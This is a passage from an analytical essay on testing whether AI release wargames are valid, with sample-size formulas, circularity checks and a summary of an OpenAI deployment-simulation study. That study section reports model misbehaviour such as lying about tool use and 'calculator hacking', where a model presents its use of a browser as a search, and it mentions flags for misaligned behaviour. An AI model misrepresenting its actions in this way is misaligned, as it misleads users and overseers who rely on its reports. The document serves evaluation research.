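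Organisers can also run both versions with players. If Emery is right that abstract games encourage escalation, groups playing the abstract version should take more risks. Drinkall built morally significant targeting decisions into a simulation because of this hypothesis. A difference between the groups would show that the level of detail affects players' choices, but not which version is closer to how officials would behave.

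### The known-difference test

In a known-difference test, organisers run the exercise on two models that independent evidence shows to differ in risk, and check whether the outcomes differ in the same direction. They also run it with a second pair of briefings that differ only in a detail irrelevant to risk.

| Pair | One briefing | The other briefing | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model has never taken over a hardened test network | The model takes over the same network in every run | More groups restrict the abler model, and adjudicators report more harm from it |
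| Irrelevant detail | The company has its headquarters in Denver | The company has its headquarters in Atlanta | Neither choices nor harm change much |

The two briefings in each pair are otherwise identical, and each group sees only one. Without the pair that differs only in an irrelevant detail, organisers couldn't tell whether players were responding to the danger or to any fact that stood out.

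If players make the same choices whether or not a model has the ability, they may have ignored it, or the same option may be best for both models. Players' private estimates of damage help distinguish these explanations. If they expect more damage from the more capable model but still choose trusted access for both, they noticed the ability and decided it didn't change which option was best.

The ability pair is based on the Zero Energy results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Using real models from those two generations could muddle the comparison, because the more capable generation also refused far more requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. It may therefore not be the riskier one when the public can reach it only through OpenAI's service. Giving two invented models identical safeguards avoids this problem. Organisers could also ask players whether to publish the weights, since publication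 would let attackers try to remove the safeguards from either model.

Testing the adjudicators takes much less effort because it doesn't require players. Organisers can take decisions from old sessions, randomly assign the more capable model to half of them, and ask adjudicators to rule on them without knowing the purpose of the test. The adjudicators should report more harm from the more capable model, and their rulings should not depend on the company's city.

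Inconsistent rulings will make a real difference look smaller. When Epstein's AI judges could set the odds freely, about 15% of outcomes changed on a second run, which would happen if each ruling had roughly an 8% chance of being wrong. At that rate, a real rise in successful attacks from 50% to 80% would appear as a rise to only about 75%. Organisers would then need about 58 rulings for each model to detect it, instead of 39.

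### Where the risk ranking comes from

Evidence independent of the exercise has to show that one model is more dangerous than the other. It can come from trials that compare people with and without access to a model, attacks on test networks, or records of real misuse. Specialists outside the design team should use this evidence to rank the models before anyone sees the exercise's results.

The test is circular if the same evidence also determines the outcomes. Suppose designers use Zero Energy to set the dice thresholds, so that an attack succeeds on a roll of 5 or more with the more capable model and 15 or more with the weaker one. If the adjudicated harm then agrees with Zero Energy, this shows only that the designers copied the numbers correctly.

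The players' briefing can include the Zero Energy result, because the organisers want to see how players respond to it. Designers should write the adjudicators' rules from one set of tests and check the outcomes against another, such as attacks on a different network. Separate tests can still share a flaw. If none of the test networks has a security team, all the tests will overstate the danger to well-defended companies, although they may still rank the models correctly.

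Circularity can also develop over several years. Luo and colleagues warn that once an imperfect simulation enters the policy record, people may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate later models against it. If a second release exercise took its attack rates from the first, agreement between them would add no evidence that either is accurate.

### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose 50% of groups would restrict the weaker model and 80% would restrict the abler one. A standard formula gives the number of sessions each version needs:

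n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The formula gives 38.5, so organisers need 39 sessions per version, or 78 in total. Detecting smaller differences takes far more sessions.

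| True shares choosing restriction | Sessions per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's exact test suits small samples better. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the one observed. With it, organisers would need about 45 sessions per version to detect the rise from 50% to 80%.

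With five sessions per version, a result of 5 out of 5 against 1 out of 5 is just significant on Fisher's test (p = 0.048), but 5 out of 5 against 2 out of 5 is not (p = 0.17). If the true shares were 80% and 50%, organisers would get a significant result only about 7% of the time. Any significant result would also show a gap of at least 80 percentage points, greatly overstating the true gap of 30.

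Existing exercises fall well short of these numbers. FlowGPT and the RAND exercises had between three and ten sessions each, and even the 43 games of Intelligence Rising would be too few. These exercises had other purposes, but games designed to test hypotheses have the same problem. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had not adequately calculated statistical significance, accounted for errors or run enough control games. They attribute the small number of runs to limited resources.

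Organisers can run fewer sessions by combining the two pairs. They would write four briefings, one for each combination of ability and city, and run 20 sessions with each. All 80 sessions would help measure both effects, provided the city doesn't change how players respond to the ability. Several institutes could share the work by running ten sessions each with the same materials.

A more informative measure also reduces the number of sessions needed. Suppose groups' caution follows a bell curve, and a group restricts the model when its caution passes some point. A rise from 50% to 80% in the share of groups restricting the model then corresponds to a shift of 0.84 standard deviations in average caution. If organisers could measure caution directly on a scale, they would need only about 24 sessions per version to detect that shift. A rough five-point scale would save fewer sessions.

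Organisers would need more sessions to show that the city doesn't matter than to show that the ability does. If they ran 39 sessions for each city and about half the groups chose restriction in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −22 to +22 percentage points. They would need about 107 sessions per city to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 20 points in either direction.

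With fewer sessions, they can test directly whether the ability changed choices more than the city did. A significant effect for the ability and a non-significant one for the city wouldn't show this, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

### Past releases as tests

Organisers can also compare an exercise with reality by replaying a past release. Rohrer, in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, suggests doing this with historical battles. Players repeat the simplified battle many times to produce a range of outcomes, and the organisers check whether the real outcome is consistent with that range. Rohrer cautions that a match does not confirm each of the simplifications. For instance, an exercise could overstate both the attackers' skill and the speed of repairs and still produce the right amount of damage.

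Major releases like those of 2026 are too rare to provide many tests. Random guessing would get all three of three yes-or-no outcomes right one time in eight, and all five of five right one time in 32. Companies and officials also learned from each release, which affected later ones. Players who remember the Fable 5 shutdown may repeat it, so designers would need to disguise the case.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. Luo and colleagues argue that forecasts for policy therefore can't be validated by ordinary prediction accuracy. For example, if no attacker used the Fable 5 jailbreak while the model was off, the shutdown might have prevented an attack, or nobody might have attempted one anyway.

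The release decision also affects how many incidents are recorded. Suppose one model would lead to 20 serious incidents after a public release but only 4 under trusted access, while a safer model would lead to 6 after a public release. If the company restricts the first and releases the second publicly, the record will show 4 incidents for the more dangerous model and 6 for the safer one. An exercise that correctly ranked the first model as more dangerous would then appear to be wrong.

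Checking one part of an exercise at a time avoids some of these difficulties. People can observe how long repairs take under the policy a company actually chose, so the repair times in *The Oracle's Gambit* could be compared with those from Project Glasswing. Military experience suggests that such checks can reveal large errors. In Downes-Martin and colleagues' report, Hanley cites work by the retired navy captain Wayne Hughes in which data from structured exercises differed from combat data by factors of three, five, seven or more.

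### A simulation that OpenAI compared with real use

OpenAI has compared a simulation with later deployment data, though on a narrower question than most release exercises cover. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The researchers started with users' conversations with an older model, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates.

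The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real results. They registered one set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, still without looking at the results. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

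OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

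The simulation was better at predicting direction. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which cover only disallowed content and use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of such content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Release exercises could also aim to predict direction, since players often need an exact figure less than they need to know whether a new model is more dangerous.

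Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not more accurate overall. It did better where rates had changed a lot and worse where they had barely changed. Anyone who presents a release exercise as a forecast should likewise compare it with a simple guess, such as that the new model will cause as much harm as the last one.

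The researchers also traced the source of the errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation rather than a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation's technical setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Organisers of a release exercise could copy this step by giving adjudicators the decisions that a company and its attackers really made. Any remaining error in the adjudicated harm would then come from the adjudication rather than the players' choices.

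Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. A separate analysis by OpenAI found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. These forecasts can distinguish common misbehaviour from very rare misbehaviour, but they are not precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

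These figures measure how models behave, not how much harm attackers do with them. A reply that explains how to commit a crime counts as misbehaviour whether or not anybody acts on it. Old conversations also can't show how attackers would adapt to a more capable model. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, so OpenAI still relies on red-team tests for rare dangers.

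OpenAI used the method again before releasing Astra, simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is also evidence about the model's own behaviour, and it doesn't show what a criminal could do with the model.

Organisers of release exercises could still borrow the practice of writing forecasts down. Before a launch, they could predict how many accounts the company will ban for hacking in the first three months, when the first serious jailbreak will occur, and when a rival will match the model. The company could later compare these forecasts with its records. A rise in bans might reflect better detection rather than more attackers, so the company would also need to publish any changes to its monitoring.

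### Insight or prediction

Many wargamers would object that these checks rest on a misunderstanding of what games are for. In Downes-Martin and colleagues' report, Peter Perla writes, "Games do not predict—people do." Perla argues that a game gives players an experience from which they form their own judgements, and that people can learn from a single game, as they did from the single German campaign of 1940. Hanley adds that no war has ever repeated itself, so a computer simulation that always gives the same answer isn't more valid than a game that doesn't. Hanley thinks games are good at exposing plans that would fail against an intelligent opponent.

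This is a good defence of exploratory exercises. The telecommunications problem in Robot Insurgency was worth knowing about even though only one group noticed it. Officials can follow it up without running 39 sessions, by checking which of their plans need a working telephone network.

But the defence doesn't cover every claim people base on games. Perla judges an insight by whether it leads to actions or predictions that turn out to be right, and somebody still has to check that against the world. Perla also warns about people who say "We proved that in the wargame," and endorses Ed McGrady's argument that games come closer than other techniques to predicting how people will act. McGrady may be right, but this is a claim about prediction, so it needs evidence.

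| Claim from a release exercise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "Our plan fails if the telephone network is down." | A look at the plan |
| "Officials become more cautious when a model can attack networks by itself." | A known-difference test with enough groups of officials |
| "Most officials would restrict this model." | Many groups of representative officials, and a comparison with real decisions |
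| "Trusted access would cause less harm than public release." | Sensitivity analysis, coarse and detailed models that agree, and a test of the adjudicators against separate evidence |
| "Attacks would rise by 40% after release." | All of the checks on adjudicated harm, and a comparison with later data |

Organisers can often avoid an expensive check by claiming less. After four sessions in which every group chose trusted access, they could report that result and the reasons the players gave, but not that officials in general prefer trusted access. Even if one in three groups of officials would choose something else, all four groups would still choose trusted access about 20% of the time.
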